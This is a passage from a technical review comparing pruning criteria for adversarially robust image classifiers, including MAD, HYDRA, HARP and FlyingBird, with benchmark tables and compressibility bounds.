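Lee, Kim and Ro (2022), in *Masking Adversarial Damage*, score individual weights by how much they affect the loss under attack. Their method builds on Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, which estimates how the loss changes when the weights change by $\Delta w$:

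$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\Delta w + \frac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^\top H\,\Delta w$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. In a fully trained network the loss is near a minimum, so the slope in the first term is close to zero. Removing weight $k$ means $\Delta w_k = -w_k$. If the weights don't interact, the loss rises by

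$$\Delta L_k = \frac{1}{2}\,w_k^2\,H_{kk}$$

Optimal Brain Damage prunes the weights whose removal is estimated to increase the loss least. Unlike magnitude pruning, it can therefore keep a small weight if the loss is very sensitive to it.

This does not carry over directly to attacked images. Even an adversarially trained network misclassifies around half of them, so the loss is not at a minimum and the first term is not zero. Lee, Kim and Ro get around this by finding a point where it should be. For each batch of attacked images, they multiply every weight by a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjust these values over 20 steps until the network classifies the images well. If $m^*$ is the resulting mask, the slope is close to zero at the masked weights $w \odot m^*$. The original weights differ from these by $w \odot (1-m^*)$, which gives

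$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{MAD}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[w \odot (1-m^*)\right]^\top H \left[w \odot (1-m^*)\right]$$

The adversarial saliency estimates how much the loss on the attacked images rises when the masked weights return to their original values.

Suppose two weights that don't interact have values of 1.0 and 0.4, mask values of 0.9 and 0.5, and curvatures of 2 and 10. The mask changes them by 0.1 and 0.2, so their MAD scores are ½ × 2 × 0.01 = 0.01 and ½ × 10 × 0.04 = 0.2. MAD would remove the weight of 1.0 because its score is lower, whereas magnitude pruning would remove the weight of 0.4.

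The full Hessian of a network with millions of weights is too large to compute. Lee, Kim and Ro approximate it one layer at a time from the gradients and the layer's inputs. They keep the interactions between weights that feed the same output channel and ignore those between channels. They average the scores over many images, because a mask fitted to one set of attacked images doesn't suit others. Then they remove the lowest-scoring weights and adversarially train the rest for another 60 epochs.

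MAD's aim is nearly the reverse of pruning perturbation-sensitive features. It gives the highest scores to weights that, in the words of Lee, Kim and Ro, "easily flip model predictions for adversarial examples". A method that removes weights that amplify perturbations would prune these first, but MAD keeps them, on the reasoning that adversarial training makes the network robust through weights with this much influence on the loss.

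A weight that the mask leaves at its full value has $1 - m^* = 0$ and therefore a score of zero, even if the mask left it unchanged because the network couldn't classify the images without it. Averaging probably reduces this effect, since different images need different masks, but the score still doesn't simply measure how much robustness the network would lose without a weight.

On CIFAR-10, with 90% of the weights removed (a pruning rate of 10x), accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was:

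| Network | Unpruned | Magnitude | ADMM | HYDRA | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 45.9% | 42.4% | 42.9% | 43.5% | 45.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 49.4% | 47.8% | 46.9% | 47.6% | 48.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 52.7% | 48.2% | 49.4% | 50.8% | 51.5% |

MAD largely preserves robustness on CIFAR-10, losing about a point compared with the unpruned networks. It beats magnitude pruning by 0.4 to 3.3 points and the best competing method by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Lee, Kim and Ro ran the competing methods themselves, so the independent benchmark by Piras and colleagues is a better guide to such small differences.

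On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the networks pruned with MAD were 2.3 to 2.7 points more robust than the unpruned ones. The criterion is probably only part of the reason, since magnitude pruning also improved the ResNet-18 there, from 50.5% to 51.6%, and all the pruned networks got an extra round of adversarial training.

The ablation compares MAD with removing weights at random and with removing the highest-scoring weights first. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, again with adversarial training after pruning, the results were:

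| Weights removed | Clean, 90% sparsity | AutoAttack, 90% sparsity | Clean, 99% sparsity | AutoAttack, 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.5% | 39.7% | 46.3% | 28.4% |
| Highest saliency | 69.6% | 38.7% | 53.2% | 30.1% |
| Lowest saliency (MAD) | 81.4% | 45.1% | 61.5% | 35.0% |

The score is good at finding weights the network can do without. At 90% sparsity, removing the lowest-scoring weights beats random removal by 5.4 points. Magnitude pruning, which needs no attack or Hessian, reaches 42.4% and gets half of that advantage.

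The score is much less informative about the highest-scoring weights. Removing them is only a point worse than random removal at 90% sparsity, and slightly better at 99%. Removing them should have clearly beaten random removal if they were mainly amplifiers that a network would be better off without, and should have been much worse if they were indispensable. Retraining may blur the difference, because the remaining 10% of the weights can learn to do some of what the removed weights did.

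Saliency is highest in the first layers of the network, so MAD prunes those layers least. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) neutralised the neurons most sensitive to attacks in vision transformers. Doing so in the first layer alone kept accuracy under attack high, while doing so only in the last few layers left it near zero. Both studies place the sensitive parts in the early layers, but MAD protects them and the transformer method suppresses them. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results by stabilising the later half of a VGG-16, so the location of the sensitive parts may depend on the architecture or on how the method intervenes.

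MAD needs adversarial examples to fit the masks, compute the scores and retrain the network. Fitting the masks probably takes only about as much compute as a few epochs of adversarial training, so most of the compute goes to the 60 epochs of retraining. Like PwoA, MAD removes individual weights, so it mainly saves memory.

### Scores proposed since 2024

Most of the newer work on adversarial robustness supports keeping sensitive weights. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks the parameters of a vision transformer by the size of the gradients they accumulate during adversarial training. Zeroing the top-ranked parameters in a trained network reduced accuracy far more than zeroing random ones, and robust accuracy fell proportionally more than clean accuracy. The method uses the ranking to choose which parameters to train and freezes the rest.

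Unlike MAD's ablation, that experiment involved no retraining, which may be why it found a much clearer difference from random removal. The top-ranked parameters are also the ones that adversarial training was pushing hardest to change, so zeroing them probably undoes much of the training.

*S2AP* applies to pruning methods that learn their scores, such as HYDRA. Its premise is that the search for scores can end in a sharp minimum, where tiny changes in the scores greatly change the loss and make the choice of weights unstable. S2AP therefore searches for scores that keep the loss low even when they change slightly. This makes the selection more stable and the pruned networks more robust, but S2AP still ranks weights by how useful they are under attack.

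Most methods that remove sensitive parts target sensitivity to something other than adversarial perturbations. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removes weights whose gradients disagree between image styles, such as photographs and sketches, to help networks cope with unfamiliar styles. With 80% of the weights removed, the networks also outperformed their dense counterparts under FGSM and PGD at nearly every attack strength. The paper suggests that the same weights are sensitive to both style changes and adversarial perturbations, but acknowledges that the two sensitivities are distinct quantities. Gradient masking could also explain the result, because the networks were not tested against a stronger attack such as AutoAttack.

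*Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025) fits a regression that uses a layer's outputs to distinguish clean training images from noisy ones, then removes the neurons with the largest coefficients. This is close to the original idea of pruning units that react to corruption, but the corruption is noise in the training data rather than a perturbation chosen by an attacker.

*Robust filter pruning guided by deep frequency features for edge* targets adversarial examples, based on the observation that robust networks concentrate on the low-frequency parts of an attacked image's feature maps (broad shapes rather than fine texture). The method scores each filter by the ratio of low- to high-frequency content in its output and removes the lowest-scoring filters, layer by layer. Rescaling a filter's output doesn't change this ratio, so the method avoids the main weakness of the vulnerability score.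 But it would penalise a filter that detects fine texture even if an attack barely changes its output.

Another alternative to permanent removal is to suppress channels separately for each image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that work on two such methods, CAS and CIFS, found that non-robust features are often concentrated in particular channels. Later researchers objected that discarding these features wastes useful information, and proposed recalibrating them instead. The objection is stronger for pruning, which removes a channel for every image, including images the network can't classify correctly without it. But suppressing channels image by image saves no memory, since the network has to keep them all.

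A score can also determine how much to prune from each layer rather than which weights to remove. *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity* (2024) measures the sensitivity of whole layers and sets their pruning rates accordingly. It compared five criteria for choosing weights in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10: random selection, magnitude, two based on derivatives of the loss, and a version of magnitude adjusted for each layer. The choice of criterion had only a limited influence on clean and robust accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with MAD's ablation, in which random removal lost 5.4 points, unless the layers' pruning rates explain much of the difference. MAD ranks weights across the whole network, so its ranking determines both the pruning rates and the weights removed, and the ablation does not separate the two effects.

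## Whether the choice of criterion matters under strong attacks

The choice of criterion affects robustness under strong attacks, mostly when a method removes 95% of the weights or more. But the criteria that do well keep the weights that are most useful under attack, or the largest ones. In the largest AutoAttack comparison so far, the best method at 90% and 95% sparsity prunes by magnitude. How many weights a method removes from each layer seems to matter about as much as which weights it removes. Criteria that remove perturbation-sensitive units do not seem to have had a controlled test under a strong attack.

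### Changing only the selection rule

A test of whether the criterion matters under strong attacks would change only the rule for choosing what to remove, and keep the network, the retraining and the number of units or weights removed from each layer the same. Comparing the sensitivity score with random choice would show whether it carries any information, and comparing it with magnitude would show whether it is worth the compute.

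*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) comes closest, although its criterion doesn't measure sensitivity. It gives each weight a score, initially proportional to the weight itself. It then freezes the weights and runs attacked images through the network with only the top-scoring weights switched on. Gradient descent adjusts all the scores, including those of the weights that are off. Finally, HYDRA removes the lowest-scoring weights and fine-tunes the rest adversarially.

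For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the group changed the way of choosing weights and kept the fine-tuning the same. The unpruned network had 51.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The pruned ones had:

| How the weights were chosen | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA scores, starting from the weights | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| Magnitude | 47.7% | 45.2% | 34.1% |
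| HYDRA scores, starting from random values | 44.8–45.2% | 42.1–42.5% | 36.4–36.8% |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 45.6% | 42.3% | 24.6% |

HYDRA beats magnitude pruning by 1.8 points at 90% sparsity and 7.6 points at 99%, but this advantage depends on initializing its scores from the weight magnitudes. When the scores start from random values, the same search does worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95%. HYDRA is therefore best seen as a correction to magnitude pruning that matters more as fewer weights remain.

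Sehwag and colleagues did not test random pruning of the trained network. The ablation in Masking Adversarial Damage (MAD) included it, but the layers' pruning rates changed along with the criterion.

*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) applied several pruning methods to the same adversarially trained networks. Adversarial retraining improved most of the pruned networks, and many then outperformed the networks they were pruned from. A criterion tested with retraining therefore needs to be compared with another criterion under the same retraining.

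Different criteria pick different weights. *Two is Better than One* (2025) scored one small convolutional network in several ways, and the importance ranking changed with the scoring method. This doesn't show that any ranking is better, because retraining can make up for many different choices.

### What 26 methods use to rank weights

The survey by Piras and colleagues, which came out in 2024 and in a revised form in 2025, lists the criterion of each of its 26 methods:

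| Criterion | Methods |
|---|---|
| Magnitude, with nothing added | 7 |
| Magnitude, after an optimisation procedure such as ADMM | 4 |
| Magnitude, after a penalty or reparameterisation that shrinks weights | 2 |
| Learned or estimated importance scores | 11 |
| Other (gradient size, Bayesian sampling) | 2 |

Half of the methods, including PwoA, end by removing the smallest weights. The importance scores mostly estimate how much robustness would be lost by removing a weight or filter. Only two of the 11 methods clearly target the features that attacks exploit. One removes filters with a lot of high-frequency output, and the other uses batch normalisation scaling factors as a proxy for the same thing.

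Piras and colleagues found that few papers that propose a complicated criterion compare it with plain magnitude pruning. The attacks used to test these methods were also often weak. Only nine of the 26 methods had any AutoAttack result, and three were tested using PGD with fewer than ten steps.

### The re-test with AutoAttack

Piras and colleagues then re-ran the methods whose code they could get to work. They pruned ResNet-18 and VGG-16 and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test set. Several methods failed to train on SVHN, so the main conclusions rest on CIFAR-10. The tables cover ten methods but omit ANP-VS and both methods that target high-frequency features.

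These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 after unstructured pruning, for the methods most relevant here:

| Method | Removes | ResNet-18, 90% | ResNet-18, 95% | ResNet-18, 99% | VGG-16, 90% | VGG-16, 95% | VGG-16, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | Smallest weights, during training | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% | 43.95% | 44.47% | 40.49% |
| HARP | Lowest learned scores, with learned layer rates | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% | 42.83% | 41.21% | 42.02% |
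| HYDRA | Lowest learned scores | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% | 43.81% | 42.61% | 35.56% |
| PwoA | Smallest weights, after ADMM | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% | 30.49% | 26.39% | 15.43% |
| MAD | Lowest estimated effect on the loss | 41.10% | 38.96% | 29.26% | 39.80% | 38.10% | 25.90% |
| Magnitude with LAMP | Smallest weights, with unequal layer rates | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% | 40.12% | 37.81% | 33.07% |
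| Plain magnitude | Smallest weights | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% | 35.54% | 32.47% | 27.52% |

FlyingBird is the most robust method at 90% and 95% sparsity on both networks, and HARP is the most robust at 99%. FlyingBird removes the smallest weights throughout adversarial training and brings back removed weights whose gradients are large. It has the same removal rule as plain magnitude pruning but differs in its schedule and regrowth. The result is similar for structured pruning, where TwinRep was the most robust of four methods in all six CIFAR-10 settings. TwinRep writes each weight as the product of two learned numbers and then removes the smallest. At 90% sparsity on the ResNet-18, its robust accuracy was 44.30%, against 41.59% for HARP and 28.56% for PwoA.

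In the table, MAD scores below magnitude pruning with LAMP in five of the six columns. Much of this gap comes from the starting network. Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the original CIFAR-10 results, and their VGG-16 began at 40.30%, more than 5 points lower. At 90% sparsity, the VGG-16 lost 0.5 points, less than in the original tests, and the ResNet-18 lost 2.4, twice as much as in the original tests. MAD therefore kept most of the starting robustness at 90% sparsity. At 99%, it lost about 14 points on each network and fell slightly below plain magnitude pruning.

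PwoA's results are harder to explain. On the ResNet-18, it comes third at 90% sparsity without using adversarial examples during pruning, but drops quickly beyond that. On the VGG-16, removing 90% of the weights lowers robust accuracy from 45.09% to 30.49% and clean accuracy from 80.18% to 67.50%. Removing half of the filters instead gives almost the same robust accuracy (30.15%). If losing the wrong weights were the cause, this milder pruning should have done much better. The distillation probably failed on this network, though the benchmark doesn't include an explanation.

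The benchmark is a weak test of pruning criteria because the methods started from networks with different accuracies. HARP and PwoA started from a ResNet-18 with 49.48% accuracy, HYDRA from one with 46.92% and MAD from one with 43.50%. These differences are as large as most of the differences after pruning. Piras and colleagues give no starting accuracy for the two magnitude baselines. The benchmark shows which complete procedures produce robust sparse networks, but it can't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

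The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so the group also used HO-FMN, which tunes its settings for each network and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction for each image. One run therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget. Among the three best methods, HARP was the most robust against small perturbations and HYDRA against large ones. FlyingBird was usually ahead only in a narrow range around 8/255, the budget at which the field normally tests, so its lead in the table may be due more to that budget than to its mask.

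### Layer rates and the choice of weights

The two magnitude baselines differ only in how they divide the pruning among layers. LAMP (Layer-wise Adaptive Magnitude Pruning) calculates a separate rate for each layer from the weights, without extra training, and still removes the smallest weights within each layer. It beats the other baseline by 2.5 points at 90% sparsity and 6.9 at 99% on the ResNet-18, and by 4.6 to 5.6 points on the VGG-16. These gains are about as large as HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning in its own controlled test.

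HARP and HYDRA learn pruning scores in much the same way, but HARP adds penalty terms that let it learn each layer's pruning rate too. *S2AP* trained both with the same recipe and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On a ResNet-18, HARP's robust accuracy was higher by 1.3 points at 80% sparsity, 2.7 at 90%, 5.3 at 95% and 6.1 at 99%. Pruning an equal share of every layer, as HYDRA does, probably harms the small layers first, and the damage grows as less of the network is left.

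Adding S2AP's search for stable scores to either method raised robust accuracy by about 0.3 to 1.3 points. For HYDRA on the ResNet-18, the gain was smaller than or close to the standard deviation between runs. S2AP also smooths the fine-tuning, so the mask may not account for all of the gain.

A sensitivity score that ranks units across a whole network also sets each layer's pruning rate. The vulnerability score, for example, would prune more from layers with large activations. A gain or loss could therefore come from how the score happens to divide pruning among layers, even if it were useless for choosing between units in the same layer.

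### Gains from pruning with clean images only

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, report that pruning makes networks more robust without adversarial training. They pruned ordinary networks, fine-tuned them on clean images, and compared them with the unpruned versions. The tests were FGSM at 8/255, a black square covering the centre of the image, and common corruptions such as blur and contrast changes. Only FGSM uses the network's gradients, and it takes a single step.

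They also compared five criteria for choosing filters in a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. The criteria rate a filter by the L1 norm of its weights, the average size of its output, the rank of its feature maps, the effect of its removal on the predictions (KL divergence) and its statistical relation to the labels (PLS). None of them refers to perturbations. The changes in accuracy, in points, were:

| Criterion | Corruptions | Covered centre | FGSM | Clean images |
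|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | +1.64 | −0.80 | +3.75 | +0.38 |
| Average output | +0.96 | −0.09 | +4.29 | +0.51 |
| Rank of feature maps | +0.93 | +2.92 | +3.18 | +0.39 |
| KL divergence | +0.82 | +0.73 | +3.00 | +0.34 |
| PLS | +1.58 | +2.76 | +3.68 | +0.60 |

The gains under FGSM were all between 3.00 and 4.29 points, so the criterion made little difference. The network architecture made a larger one, as FGSM accuracy with PLS rose by 0.64 points on a MobileNetV2 and fell by 2.21 points on a VGG-16.

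Other results in the paper suggest that the selection of particular filters was not the cause. When Jordao and Pedrini trained the pruned ResNet-56 from random weights, one of their two training schedules gave a gain of 3.64 points under FGSM, almost the same as fine-tuning the surviving filters. With random weights, the filters in a layer are interchangeable, so the criterion affects only how many each layer has. They also removed filters one at a time without retraining. For about 80% of the filters, removal raised accuracy under FGSM and lowered clean accuracy by at most one point. Because removing most filters gives this benefit, it is weak evidence about which ones amplify perturbations.

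The gains would probably disappear under a stronger attack. With PLS, accuracy under FGSM went from 21.60% to 25.28%, so both networks misclassify about three quarters of the images after a single step. Shafahi and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 fall to about zero accuracy under PGD at the same budget, and nothing in the pruning or the clean-image fine-tuning would prevent this. A small difference might remain at a much smaller budget. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) criticizes a similar earlier claim, that sparse networks resist FGSM better than dense ones. The earlier study used one budget and one pruning method, which can't support a general conclusion.

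Jordao and Pedrini also attacked the pruned network with images made for the unpruned one, and its accuracy was higher than under a direct attack. The unpruned network also did better against images made for the pruned one, and the two accuracies were almost equal, at about 33% and 34%. Attack images work less well on a network they weren't made for, whether or not that network is pruned.

### Compressibility and sensitive directions

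In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue that networks that are easy to prune in whole units tend to be easier to attack. A layer is compressible if a few of its parts hold most of its weight. The researchers study neuron compressibility, where the parts are units, and spectral compressibility, where the parts are singular values, which measure how much the weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. A spectrally compressible layer is close to low-rank.

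An attack can change a unit's output by at most the size of the input change times the L1 norm of the unit's weights. The limit for a whole layer therefore depends on the largest of these norms, the operator norm $\|W\|_\infty$. Suppose 100 units each have a single weight of 1. The sum of the squared weights is 100 and the operator norm is 1. If four units have a single weight of 5 each and the rest have none, the sum of squares is still 100 but the operator norm is 5. An attack that moves the inputs by 0.1 can then move a unit's output by 0.5 instead of 0.1.

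The theorem states this for any layer of width $h$:

$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\epsilon_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\left(\frac{\sqrt{h k_r}+h\epsilon_r}{k_\nu}\right)\|W\|_F$$

Here $k_\nu$ is the number of dominant units, and $\epsilon_\nu$ is the share of the total L1 norm that belongs to the rest. The spread $\beta_\nu$ is 0 if the dominant units are equally large and close to 1 if the largest is much larger than the smallest. The symbols $k_r$ and $\epsilon_r$ describe the weights inside each unit in the same way, and $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. The proof combines two bounds. The largest unit is at most $(1-\epsilon_\nu)/(k_\nu(1-\beta_\nu))$ times the total, because the dominant units together hold a share $1-\epsilon_\nu$ of the total and each is at least $1-\beta_\nu$ times as large as the largest. The total is at most $(\sqrt{h k_r}+h\epsilon_r)\|W\|_F$.

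Fewer dominant units and a larger spread both raise this limit. A higher limit doesn't prove that the norm itself is higher, so the appendix adds a bound from below. If each unit has all its weight in its $k_r$ largest entries, the bound reduces to

$$\frac{1-\epsilon_\nu}{k_\nu}\|W\|_F \le \|W\|_\infty$$

If the overall size of the weights stays fixed, concentrating them in fewer units must therefore eventually increase the operator norm. A similar pair of bounds holds for singular values under attacks that limit the perturbation's overall length.

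To cover a whole network, the group multiplies the bounds for the layers and corrects for the fact that the most sensitive directions of neighbouring layers rarely line up. This gives a limit $\hat{L}$ on how much the hidden layers can magnify a perturbation. For a classifier with two classes, logistic loss and output weights $C$, an attack with budget $\delta$ can then raise the average loss from $F$ to at most

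$$F^{\mathrm{adv}} \le F + \delta\,\hat{L}\,\|C\|_1$$

In small MNIST networks with different degrees of spectral compressibility, the corresponding bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured gap between attacked and clean loss. But the bound was about ten times too large, so it is useful for comparing networks but not for predicting the loss of any one of them.

The experiments used penalties that favour a few large units, or low-rank layers, to make networks more compressible, and mostly measured robustness before any pruning. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell as compressibility rose in fully connected networks, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The clearest example is a Swin Transformer fine-tuned on SVHN, where the strongest penalty lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 87.5% and robust accuracy from 38.4% to 8.3%.

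The main attack was a version of PGD from AutoAttack. The budget was 2/255 for networks without full adversarial training, because their robust accuracy would all have been near zero at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 experiments showed the same pattern under the full AutoAttack and Square Attack, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. On the ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, mild penalties sometimes raised robustness slightly, but stronger ones lowered it.

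Adversarial training with half of each batch attacked at 8/255 made all the networks more robust, but the compressible ones were still less robust than the ordinary ones by about as much as before. Barsbey and colleagues then pruned whole filters from an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The version trained to be compressible kept its accuracy much better as more filters were pruned, but it did not match the unpruned ordinary version at any pruning rate. Fine-tuning after pruning also reduced robustness much faster than clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning was adversarial.

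### What this implies for removing sensitive units

The theory explains why structured magnitude pruning does little to reduce a network's sensitivity. In the example with four dominant units, suppose the other 96 have small weights instead of zero weights. Magnitude pruning removes those 96, but the operator norm stays at 5 because it depends only on the largest unit, so the layer's worst-case sensitivity does not change.

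A sensitivity criterion would remove one of the four large units instead. If they are equally large, the norm does not fall until all four are removed. If one is much larger than the others, removing it lowers the norm, but in a compressible layer that unit is likely to be important to the layer, as the most sensitive units were in the tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Suri and Evans.

Evening out the large filters looks more promising than removing them. Barsbey and colleagues penalised differences in size among the largest 5% of filters in each layer during training. They also set each layer's pruning rate by the share of weight that would be lost, instead of using one rate for all layers. Neither change removes the sensitive filters, and together they improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning.

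The theory mainly gives reason for caution about structured pruning. A smaller $k_r$ lowers the first bound, so concentrating each unit's weight in a few entries should help against the usual attacks, which limit the change to each colour value. In a test of this, a penalty on individual weights offset some of the harm from neuron compressibility. PwoA in its usual form and MAD remove individual weights, so they should be less exposed to this harm than ANP-VS, which removes channels.

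ANP-VS pushes most channels towards zero during training, the kind of concentration that lowered robustness in these experiments. Its vulnerability suppression loss may counteract this by suppressing the most distorted units. Barsbey and colleagues did not test a Bayesian mask, but they measured two other structured methods, HARP and grouped kernel pruning. Both left the network with smaller operator norms than ordinary filter pruning did, although neither is designed to control them. HARP's result could be due to training on attacked images, which its baseline did not do, but grouped kernel pruning uses no adversarial training. Comparing the operator norms of an ANP-VS network with those of an adversarially trained network that has the same number of channels in each layer would show whether the ANP-VS mask also avoids the problem.
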